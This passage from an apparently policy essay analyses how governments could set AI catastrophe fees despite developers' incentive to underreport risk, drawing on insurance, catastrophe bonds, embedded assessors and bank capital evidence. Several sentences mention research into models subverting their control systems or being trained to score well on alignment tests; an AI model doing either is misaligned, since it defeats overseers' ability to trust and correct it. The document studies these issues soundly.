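If the covered loss L is $100 billion, the weight w is 10% and the reward scale b is $10 billion, then wL equals b and the developer reports about half its true risk. A developer that believes the risk is 1% would report about 0.5%, saving about $50 million in fees and giving up about $19 million in expected reward.

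The table shows the effects of other weights at the same reward scale. The last column shows how much the developer's own report raises the fee when the developer comes to believe that its expected harm is $1 higher.

| Weight of own report | Report if the true belief is 1% | Fee increase per $1 of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0 cents |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.9 cents |
| 10% | 0.50% | 5 cents |
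| 50% | 0.17% | 8.3 cents |
| 100% | 0.09% | 9.1 cents |

Raising the weight from 10% to 100% less than doubles the amount of private information reflected in the fee, because the developer shades its report more as the weight rises. The last column cannot exceed b/L, which is 10 cents here, however large the weight is. A low weight therefore sacrifices less information than its size suggests, and it keeps the report much closer to the truth.

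Even giving the developer's report partial weight requires a large stake. At a $10 billion scale, a developer that reported 0.5% would owe about $53 billion after a catastrophe. If it had only $20 billion, the largest scale it could afford at that report would be about $3.8 billion, and a weight of 3.8% would then be enough to make it halve its report. For such a company, partial weighting would add very little of the information lost by excluding its report.

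### What the government can do with an honest report

If a developer's estimate is excluded from the calculation of its own fee, the estimate is most useful for decisions whose costs do not fall on the developer. It could help the government decide how much to spend on emergency planning, how large a reserve to hold against disasters, or which dangers public safety research should study first. The government could also infer from a large gap between the developers' estimates and the experts' that the experts were probably missing something.

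Even when developers estimate risk for the whole industry, they can save money by underreporting it if their estimates affect their own fees. If the average report of five developers set everyone's fee, each report would have a weight of 20%, and the standard lie would save the developer that told it $180 million. The government could prevent this by basing each developer's fee on the average of the other four reports.

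It is harder to keep reports from affecting safety policy. If the government bases a general rule on all the reports, each developer has a reason to understate its own risk, because each has to comply. A stricter rule for one developer, based on that developer's report, restores the full incentive to underreport, because the developer bears the compliance costs. The government would have to base such rules on other evidence, even when it had an alarming report on file. Investors who see the report can create a similar incentive.

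Developers might doubt that the government would keep a promise not to use their reports to set their fees. To a developer that cares about expected money, a 10% chance that the government will break the promise and charge for the report is the same as a fee that gives the report a weight of 10%. With a reward scale of only $1 million, a developer that believed its risk was 1% would then report about 0.0001%. A law could keep the reports in a separate agency and forbid it to share them with the office that sets fees. That might hold for a report of 1%, but no responsible government would ignore a reported 30% chance of catastrophe, and developers know this. The promise is therefore least believable for reports of high risk, which matter most.

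### How a report can still reach the fee

A developer's report can affect its fee even if the government keeps its promise, most directly when the report is published. Suppose experts read the report before they answer, and each percentage point in it moves their average by a fifth of a point. The report then has an effective weight of 20%, and a logarithmic reward would need a scale of about $13 billion to deter the standard lie.

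The government can keep survey answers sealed, but developers also publish their own assessments, which experts read. A developer could answer the survey honestly and publish a reassuring assessment. But if it feared that the sealed answer might leak or come out in court, it would have a reason to make the two match, most easily by lowering the risk estimate in its survey answer.

A developer's report can also affect its fee the following year. Online advertising auctions have the same problem when the seller uses past bids to set the reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* (Abeille, Calauzenes and El Karoui, 2018) shows that when buyers know this, they gain by bidding less than an item is worth to them, even in auctions designed to make honest bids optimal. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) describes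 two common remedies. Sellers can leave the highest bid out of their calculations, or pool many kinds of advertisement so that no single bidder has much influence. For indemnity fees, the equivalent would be to exclude a developer's past reports, as well as its current one, when setting its fee.

Delaying a report's effect on the fee does little by itself to deter underreporting. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, a $0.9 billion saving next year is worth $818 million today, and the reward scale needed to deter the lie falls only from $64 billion to about $58 billion. The delay would have to last about 24 years to reduce the saving's present value to a tenth. If the government kept a report on file and used it in full for each of the next five years, the lie would be worth $3.4 billion today, far more than the $0.9 billion from a report that counted once, immediately. A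 startup that might not exist next year would care less about future savings, but the government could not rely on that.

A's report can also affect A's own fee by a third route, through the fees of developers with similar models. Suppose A's report has a 10% weight in the fee of B, whose system uses similar methods. If experts see B's fee and revise their estimate for A by half as much, A's report has a 5% weight in its own later fee, and the standard lie saves A $45 million. The same can happen if the government fits a statistical formula that predicts risk from a model's size and design. To keep A's report out of A's fee, the government would have to keep B's fee confidential and refit the formula without A's report.

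A token reward for honesty is enough only if the developer's report has almost no effect on its fee through these routes. With a $1 million reward scale, an effective weight of about one part in 900,000 is enough to lower the report by a tenth. If the routes together gave the report an effective weight of 1%, the government would need a scale of about $9 billion to limit the understatement to a tenth.

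### Asking individual staff

The government could get inside information from a developer's employees instead of the company. Boutilier warns that employees have interests of their own, and gives the example of an expert who misreports the demand for certain products so that research money goes to the expert's own division. But an employee usually gains much less from a low fee than the company does.

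Suppose the fee depends on the average answer of 100 employees, and one of them owns 0.01% of the company. If that employee answers 0.1% instead of 1%, the fee falls by $9 million. If the company's value rises by the same amount, the employee gains $900. An outcome-scored logarithmic reward would need a scale of about $64,000 to deter this lie, compared with $64 billion to deter the company. But after a catastrophe, even an honest employee would owe about $295,000, which many employees could not pay.

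Peer-scored rewards suit employees better. Employees see internal tests that outside experts don't, and because their colleagues have seen the same tests, the results can change what an employee expects those colleagues to answer. If employees' evidence overlaps as much as the experts' does in the two-answer survey, a payment of about $5,800 for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague is enough to make them report honestly. The average payment would be about $3,400, or $340,000 for all 100 employees, compared with about $3.4 billion for the same honesty from the company.

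A founder with 10% of the shares would gain $900,000 from the same lie, so the government would have to leave founders out. Employees may also fear for their jobs. An employee who thinks a high answer brings a 1% chance of losing $300,000 in pay faces an expected loss of $3,000, more than three times what the lie would gain them on their shares.

The questions put to staff need careful design. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its staff about whether its models could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the survey was little evidence of this. It criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic supplied details of its follow-up with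 participants. An employer that can follow up on answers knows who gave them, so a government that wanted frank answers would have to collect them itself and keep the names from the company.

Collusion is the greatest danger, because colleagues talk every day and answer to the same managers. If all 100 employees answered 0.1%, the company would save $900 million, and each employee with 0.01% of the shares would gain $90,000. Each employee would also collect the $5,800, because their answers would match.

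## The view that the fee should not rest on reports

The fourth view is that a government should base the fee on something a developer cannot simply assert. Employees can all agree to give the same low answer in a survey, but that does not change how large a training run was. The government could measure a physical quantity, such as the size of a training run, use a price set by people who would lose money in a disaster, or send outside assessors into the company.

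### Fees set by a measured quantity

Nuclear indemnity fees are the clearest example. According to Trout, the US government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. If the rate were $30 per megawatt, the operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor would owe $90,000 a year, however careful it was. An operator can hardly disguise a reactor's size, so it saves nothing by making claims about risk. But the fee rewards only the choice to build a smaller reactor, which the operator makes once, at the design stage. Better training or an extra cooling system would leave the fee unchanged.

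The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, used a similar method for most of its history. *Deposit Insurance* (Pennacchi, 2009) explains that the FDIC charged every bank one-twelfth of 1% of its deposits from 1935 to 1990, and usually refunded part of that from 1950 on. Before any refund, a bank with $10 billion of deposits owed about $8.3 million. That is close to the fair premium of $10 million for a bank with a 0.1% chance of losing all its deposits, but only a twelfth of the fair premium for a bank with a 1% chance.

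Pennacchi attributes the flat rate largely to the government's difficulty in assessing risk. Pennacchi also quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who doubted that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho, because people would quickly call the difference unfair. A rule based on a measured quantity avoids that complaint by treating all companies of the same size alike.

For AI, the obvious basis for the fee is effective compute. Trout's program would charge for each training run according to its effective compute, but survey answers would determine how steeply the fee rises. A government that distrusted the answers could set the scale itself. Suppose half the developers training at a certain size have a 1% risk of causing a covered loss of $100 billion, and half have a 0.1% risk. A fee equal to the average expected harm would charge each developer $550 million. The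 riskier developers would pay about half of their expected harm, and the safer ones would pay more than five times theirs.

A developer that spent $500 million to cut its risk from 1% to 0.1% would save nothing on this fee. If the precaution required 5% more training and the fee were proportional to compute, the developer would owe an extra $27.5 million.

Economists distinguish between how much of an activity a company does and how much care it takes. Trout notes that care is usually harder for an insurer to assess. A compute fee affects only the amount of activity. That could be enough if risk depended mainly on the size of the system, but the fee gives a developer no reason to protect its models from theft or to test them before release.

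Even effective compute leaves some room for concealment, because a government agency would have to estimate its efficiency factor. Suppose a developer privately discovers how to train an equally capable, equally dangerous system with half the operations. If the agency doesn't know about the discovery, the developer's fee falls from $550 million to $275 million. The agency could check the number of operations against chip purchases and electricity bills, but it would need to see the developer's methods to find the efficiency factor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

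### Insurers in front of a government backstop

A private insurer that accepts a low estimate of risk too readily loses its own money. Pennacchi describes an arrangement for banks in which private insurers cover the first part of any loss and the government covers the catastrophic remainder. The insurers could post collateral equal to the most they might owe, so nobody would have to trust them to pay. The larger their share, the less damage the government does if it misprices the rest.

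The government could also use the insurers' price to set its own fee. Suppose insurers cover a developer's first $20 billion of losses and the government covers the next $80 billion. Each year, the developer has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe and a 5% chance of causing a $4 billion accident. The insurers expect to lose $200 million a year from each, or $400 million in total, which is 2% of their cover. If the government charged the same 2% for its own layer, the fee would be $1.6 billion a year, twice the $800 million in losses it expects to cover.

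The developer could then halve the fee by preventing the smaller accident, which the government does not cover. If the developer instead cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, the government's expected loss would fall by 90%, but the fee would fall by only 45%.

To avoid this, the insurers could share the largest losses with the government. They might cover the first $16 billion of losses and $4 billion of the next $84 billion, leaving the government to cover the other $80 billion. Their price for the $4 billion share would depend only on the risk of catastrophe. If they charged $40 million for it, the government would charge 20 times as much, $800 million, for its own share. In practice the insurers would add something for costs, profit and uncertainty, and the government would have to decide how much of that to remove.

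#### What an insurer can find out

Nuclear insurers had too few accidents to learn from, so they studied how accidents could happen. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on insurance for harm to third parties, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their findings with the operators. Members of the industry's own mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute showed them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

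A developer would still gain by hiding bad news from an insurer, because the insurer would then charge less. Unlike a survey, an insurer can inspect, refuse cover, or refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms of the policy. But if it refuses to pay after a catastrophe, the developer is left with a bill it probably cannot pay. Audits with penalties for false statements would help, but only to the extent that auditors can detect false statements and developers can pay the penalties.

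Competition between insurers may make the price less accurate. If three insurers estimate the same developer's risk at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, and the average is right, the developer will buy from the first and the market price will reflect half the true risk. Trout favors a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few large developers against catastrophe. Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive's price would be little better than a report, because the developer would be paying the premium to itself.

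Insurers do not yet seem to know much about AI risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, find that most of the risk insurers carry from AI agents falls under existing policies not written with AI in mind, so nobody charges for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. These results concern companies that use AI, not the developers that build it, but they show that having money at risk does not guarantee a good estimate of the risk.

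The same report recommends basing prices on scores from performance tests. The length of the tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so records of past losses soon become outdated. For the worst risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, it suggests a mutual for developers, government backstops and catastrophe bonds rather than relying on ordinary insurers.

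### AI catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, paying investors a high return for the risk of losing their money. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose them for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

Each developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue its bonds and hold the investors' money as collateral in safe assets. Every year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that money.

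The coupon would have a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on the developer's safety practices. A new Catastrophic Risk Index, which Reti and Weil compare to a credit rating, would measure those practices. An industry consortium or a standards authority could compile it from the work of independent evaluators. Investors would still decide what return they required, so the price would reflect both the index and their own judgment.

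How a bond defines the catastrophe also affects what its price means. A bond that pays out after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. One tied to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized control of more than a certain amount of resources, pays out sooner, but the event may not match the harm. A bond that pays out when losses across the industry pass a threshold avoids arguments over blame, but it makes careful developers share the cost of careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court confirms who is liable.

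Reti and Weil estimate that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, investors would also want an extra return of four to six times the expected loss, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even that would cover no more than a twentieth of a $100 billion catastrophe. The bonds would be useful to a government mainly as a source of prices.

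Those prices are hard to convert into probabilities. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 2.4% if investors want an extra return of four times the expected loss, but 1.7% if they want six times. On a covered loss of $100 billion, the difference changes the fee by about $700 million. The government also might not want to subtract all of the extra return from the fee. Pennacchi argues that a fair deposit insurance premium should exceed the expected loss because banks tend to fail together in bad times, when money is most valuable. An AI disaster would probably also bring down AI stocks, so the same argument applies if the fee is an insurance premium, but not if it is a tax meant to equal the expected harm.

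A small market would also be easy to distort. At a 12% coupon, a developer that pays $10 million a year supports about $83 million of bonds. If a friendly buyer accepts 6% instead, the buyer gives up $5 million a year, but the price then implies half the risk. If the government had inferred a 2% risk from the original coupon, the developer's fee would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, and the developer could easily compensate the buyer. The government would have to exclude buyers with ties to the developer, much as it would have to keep former employees with shares off a panel of experts.

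#### Whether investors know what the developer knows

Investors cannot price the results of internal tests they do not know about, so Reti and Weil would require developers to publish measures of their technical and operational risk and to accept outside audits. These requirements would remove the confidentiality that Trout's survey protects, and some of the most important evidence should not be published because it would help attackers. The bond price can reflect that evidence only if an assessor sees it and includes it in the index.

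Investors could protect themselves by demanding a higher return from developers that disclose little. Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But the bonds might also fail to sell because investors did not understand the risk or did not trust the definition of the catastrophe, so a safe developer whose bond is hard to assess might pay as much as a dangerous one.

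The risk of extinction would not affect the bonds' price. An investor who expects to lose the money only if everyone dies has no reason to ask for a higher coupon. Reti and Weil expect the bonds to reduce that risk indirectly, because the safety standards behind the index would help against every kind of disaster.

### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors with access to a developer's internal evidence could set the fee directly or supply the index behind a bond. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.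 It compared the arrangement to bank regulation, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had weaker terms. It relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact anything, although it made no redactions.

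OpenAI's program gives outsiders less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the systems that control them. The team may examine training, tests and internal use within an agreed scope, and may publicly explain the limits of its access.

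Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detailed terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests and records. They can ask for more, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI pays for computing, but Transluce accepts no fee.

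Transluce itself does not consider this comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept its promise.

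#### Whether their findings could support a fee

These assessments do not yet produce the probability needed to set a fee. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but both 0.1% and 1% might count as low, and the fees for those two risks differ by $900 million. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. More access does not necessarily resolve this. In its study of AI research at Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

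A government could ask the assessors for probabilities anyway and reward them for accuracy, in effect using them as a panel that has seen the developer's evidence. They don't pay the fee, so they wouldn't gain by underreporting the risk, and a modest reward would be enough, as it is for independent experts.

Redactions are a smaller obstacle to a fee than to public debate, because the government could read the unredacted reports in confidence. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a law could require the same for the agency that sets fees. But other developers and the public could not see why one company paid $1 billion and another $100 million, so the government would face the accusations of unfairness that Stiglitz described.

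The harder problem is that the access is voluntary. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. These objections would matter much more if the assessors' findings set the fee. A developer that faced an extra $900 million a year could end the arrangement, narrow its scope, choose more lenient assessors, or stop encouraging employees to speak freely. METR has found openness at Anthropic so far, but its findings have not raised any fee, so this is weak evidence of how open a developer would be if they did. A government would have to make access a legal condition of training large models, and choose and pay the assessors itself.

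### How much private information each method loses

The table compares the methods in a case where an internal test raises a developer's estimate of its own risk from 0.1% to 1% and the developer tells nobody. It assumes that an insurer's inspectors would discover the test 40% of the time and resident assessors 80%, and that both would then price the risk correctly. Bond investors see only public information. The discovery rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

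| Basis of the fee | Average fee after the test | Saving from hiding the test | Share of the new information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $550 million | $0 | 100% |
| Bond prices | $100 million | $900 million | 100% |
| Insurer with inspectors | $460 million | $540 million | 60% |
| Resident assessors | $820 million | $180 million | 20% |

The compute fee removes the saving from underreporting, but it does so by ignoring everything the developer has learned about its risk. Under the other methods, the developer saves exactly what the fee fails to capture, so better access both recovers information and weakens the incentive to hide it. Resident assessors lose the least information, provided the fee does not make the developer more secretive. If it did, and their discovery rate fell from 80% to 30%, they would lose more than the insurer's inspectors do in the table.

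As with a panel of experts, a developer would gladly show insurers or assessors its good news but not its bad news. A government could therefore charge every developer the high-risk rate for its size and reduce the fee only for safety that assessors had confirmed. In the example, each developer would start at $1 billion and would still pay that if it disclosed nothing, while one that proved its risk was 0.1% would pay $100 million. But a developer could still run ten tests and show only the nine that went well, so assessors would need to see a record of every test.

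## What banks did when their own risk estimates set their capital

The four views disagree partly about whether companies understate their risk when a lower estimate saves them money, and whether penalties for bad outcomes stop them. Large banks provide the best evidence. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators require more of it from banks that take more risk. Banks usually prefer to hold less, because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, began to let banks use their own risk models to calculate part of the requirement.

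### The Basel penalty

The 1996 rules cover the risk that a bank loses money on its trading. The bank reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed only 1% of the time. The capital requirement uses a ten-day figure, which many banks get by multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of ten. A bank must normally hold three times its average value-at-risk over the past 60 trading days, so one with an average of $100 million needs $300 million of capital.

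Supervisors test the reports by counting exceptions, days when a bank loses more than its one-day value-at-risk. An accurate model produces two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. If a bank has more than four, its multiplier rises.

| Exceptions in the past year | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

A bank in the yellow zone must also convince its supervisor that its model is sound, and may have to hand over detailed trading data. In the red zone, the supervisor can suspend the model and impose a harsher standard formula.

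Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million but it reports $80 million, which cuts its capital requirement from $300 million to $240 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about eight exceptions a year. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, and 3.75 times $80 million is $300 million, the same amount an honest bank would hold. The higher multiplier cancels the saving from then on, but the bank keeps whatever it saved while the exceptions were accumulating. It also has about a one in ten chance of staying in the green zone for the whole year. If it understated its risk by more than 25%, it would hold less capital than an honest bank even at the maximum multiplier, so only the supervisor's other powers deter understatements that large.

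### Exceptions at banks short of capital

For *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng collected the reported value-at-risk and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations of individual banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model would average 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54, so over the whole period they did not understate their risk.

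The number of exceptions varied widely around the average. The banks had 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. They overstated their risk in calm years, perhaps to stay clear of the yellow zone, and understated it during the financial crisis. But markets moved so violently in the crisis that honest estimates could have been too low as well.

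Begley and colleagues tested whether incentives mattered, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (shareholders' capital as a share of assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. Greater risk-taking alone cannot explain this, because a bank that takes more risk and reports it honestly has a higher value-at-risk, and its losses still exceed that figure on only one day in 100.

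Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its value-at-risk by roughly 20%, which would reduce its market-risk capital by a fifth. Market-risk capital averaged about $1.7 billion per bank in 2008, or around half of a year's dividends. The effect was larger at banks that did more trading, and after a fall in the share price, when new capital is harder to raise. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the reported value-at-risk.

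#### Separating the incentive from bad models

A bank can have many exceptions because its model is poor, and the crisis may have hurt the banks with the worst models most. Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones to distinguish poor models from deliberate underreporting.

Supervisors count exceptions over four quarters. A bank with three or fewer in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone if it is careful. A bank with four or more will probably enter the yellow zone even if it reports honestly, so it has less to lose from another exception. Luck alone can make the difference between three exceptions and four, so banks with three should have models of similar quality to banks with four. If poor models alone explained the exceptions, the number in the next quarter would rise gradually with the past count, without a jump between three and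 four.

Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, those below the line averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter and those above it averaged 2.48, almost five times as many. Begley and colleagues found no meaningful jumps when they tested artificial lines at other counts.

The test relies on few observations, because only 24 of its 445 bank-quarters fell in the yellow group. Across the whole sample, the yellow group had 2.1 more exceptions than the green group, but the difference shrinks to about 1.2 after allowing for equity, the bank and the quarter. The link between low equity and exceptions also comes mainly from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009, they could no longer distinguish the link from zero after allowing for bank and quarter. Banks may underreport only when capital is scarce, or the crisis may have made some models less accurate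 in ways that the tests did not detect. The results held without 2007, the year when models had the least time to adjust, which favors the first explanation.

### Default estimates for the same borrower

German loan data allow a cleaner comparison. The banks reported the probability that a borrower would default within a year, which is closer to what a developer would provide. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied what happened after 2007, when the Basel II rules let banks use such estimates to set the capital for their loans. Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45 adopted the new method.

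Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's default estimates affected its capital for some loans but not for others. Many firms borrowed from two of these banks, one whose estimate for the firm affected its capital and one whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the same risk, since a firm that defaults on one loan is generally in default on all of them.

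Behn and colleagues found that risk estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates set the bank's capital. A difference of that size reduced the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. The table compares all the loans of the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate set capital | Estimate did not set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
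| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

An early draft by Behn and colleagues (2015) estimated that banks underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new method, an increase of 76%.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. But a bank can also charge more when it has little competition, so Behn and colleagues looked for other signs of a motive. Under the capital formula, a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital when the borrower is safe, and the underestimates were largest for such borrowers. Estimates were also lower at banks closer to their minimum capital, even for the same firm in the same year.

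Supervision did not prevent this. A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before approval and check it against defaults every year afterwards. The approved models predicted which borrowers would default better than the unapproved ones did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk.

The bias was stronger in new lending. By 2010, estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before. When an existing loan moved to the new method, its estimate did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have simply lowered estimates they already had. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They do not accuse the banks of fraud.

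A developer's estimate could become too low in the same way, without anyone stating a probability they didn't believe. Managers might give more weight to reassuring tests, or choose a method that usually gives low estimates.

### Choosing a lenient method

Banks can lower their reported risk through technical choices that are hard to call false. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, examined three such choices at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019.

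Banks can choose how to generate possible losses. They can replay past market movements or use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random scenarios from a statistical model and usually includes combinations that have not happened before. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported about 10% more risk. Banks can also choose how much history to use, as long as it covers at least a year. Those that used more than the minimum reported about 50% more risk, since a single year may contain no market turmoil. Banks that scaled a one-day figure up to ten days reported about 13% more risk than those that calculated the ten-day figure directly.

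In calm markets, the more lenient choices rarely caused enough exceptions to bring a penalty. Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely on average to make conservative choices. They used Monte Carlo less and were less likely to look back beyond the minimum period. They were also less likely to calculate the ten-day figure directly, which does not fit this pattern because direct calculation tended to give a lower result. Merrouche and colleagues (2026), in the version due to appear in the *Review of Corporate Finance Studies*, add that banks with a more lenient simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

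A regulator could prescribe the method, as Mariathasan and colleagues recommend for some of these choices. That works when experts agree on which method is more accurate. Experts have not settled on a method for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe, so a developer could defend a wide range of estimates. The regulator could not use past losses to choose among them.

### Whether the penalties were too small

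Under Sizova's condition, a penalty keeps reports honest only if it rises faster as the reported risk falls. Sizova also examined the penalties that 19 large banks faced from 2002 to 2016. Seven never had one. The penalties were extra capital that a bank had to hold, not fines. The average addition to the multiplier was 0.09, and the average reported value-at-risk was about $150 million, so the average penalty was at least $13 million.

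Penalties gave banks little reason to improve their models. The 19 banks reported 98 revisions, and most of those Sizova could classify reduced the capital requirement. One statistical method suggests that each additional exception in the past year raised the chance of switching to a stricter model by about three percentage points. Another suggests that raising the chance by that much took ten exceptions, enough to put a bank in the red zone.

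A US rule that required large banks to report their market risk in more detail from 2013 did not help either. At the eight US banks in the sample, reported risk fell after the rule took effect, and exceptions rose. Every model revision these banks reported after that reduced their capital requirement.

These results are stronger evidence that banks respond to incentives than that penalties cannot work. Banks overstated their risk in calm years, when they had a clean record to protect, and had more exceptions after they lost it. A larger penalty might have kept them honest in the crisis too, but a higher multiplier would have required a bank to hold more capital when capital was hardest to raise. Begley and colleagues suggest varying the penalty with the scarcity of capital. They also suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, so that a bad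 quarter for everyone would count less against any one bank.

### How regulators have limited internal models

Regulators have since reduced what banks can gain from a low estimate. The Basel Committee's final Basel III package replaced several methods for operational risk (the risk of losses from events such as fraud and system failures) with one standard formula. It also introduced an output floor. A bank's own estimates cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

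The Committee changed the basis for trading capital from value-at-risk to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Supervisors still count value-at-risk exceptions to check the models. Sizova criticizes the new rules for halving the penalties added to the capital multiplier, from a maximum of 1 to 0.5. But the basic multiplier also fell by half, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest penalty is still only a third of the basic requirement.

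The United States may go further. On March 19, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC proposed a new capital framework. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), banks with at least $700 billion in assets would replace their current two sets of calculations with one mostly standard set. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* reports that the proposal would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk. Banks could still use models for market risk, under what Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) calls a more restrictive hybrid approach. The proposal leaves out the international output floor for market risk.

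A 2023 proposal would also have ended internal models for credit and operational risk, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors. The new proposal had broader support, and the Federal Reserve approved it by six votes to one. It set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). It was still a proposal in July 2026, when R Street Institute published *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*.

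The proposal would keep internal models for trading, where they can be checked against losses every day, and remove them where checking takes longer. This split fits the evidence on underreporting, but regulators may have chosen it for other reasons. The OCC (2026) said its aims were better sensitivity to risk, less burden and more consistency between banks. If models should be judged by how often they can be tested, a catastrophe forecast is a much worse basis for a charge than the loan estimates that US regulators want to stop using.

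An output floor could also limit what a developer saves by underreporting. In the earlier example of a fee based on compute, developers of a certain size paid $550 million. With a floor of 72.5%, a developer could use its own estimate to lower that fee to about $399 million, so it could save at most $151 million by lying. A developer that really had reduced its risk to 0.1% would also have to pay $399 million, almost four times its expected harm.

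### What carries over to AI developers

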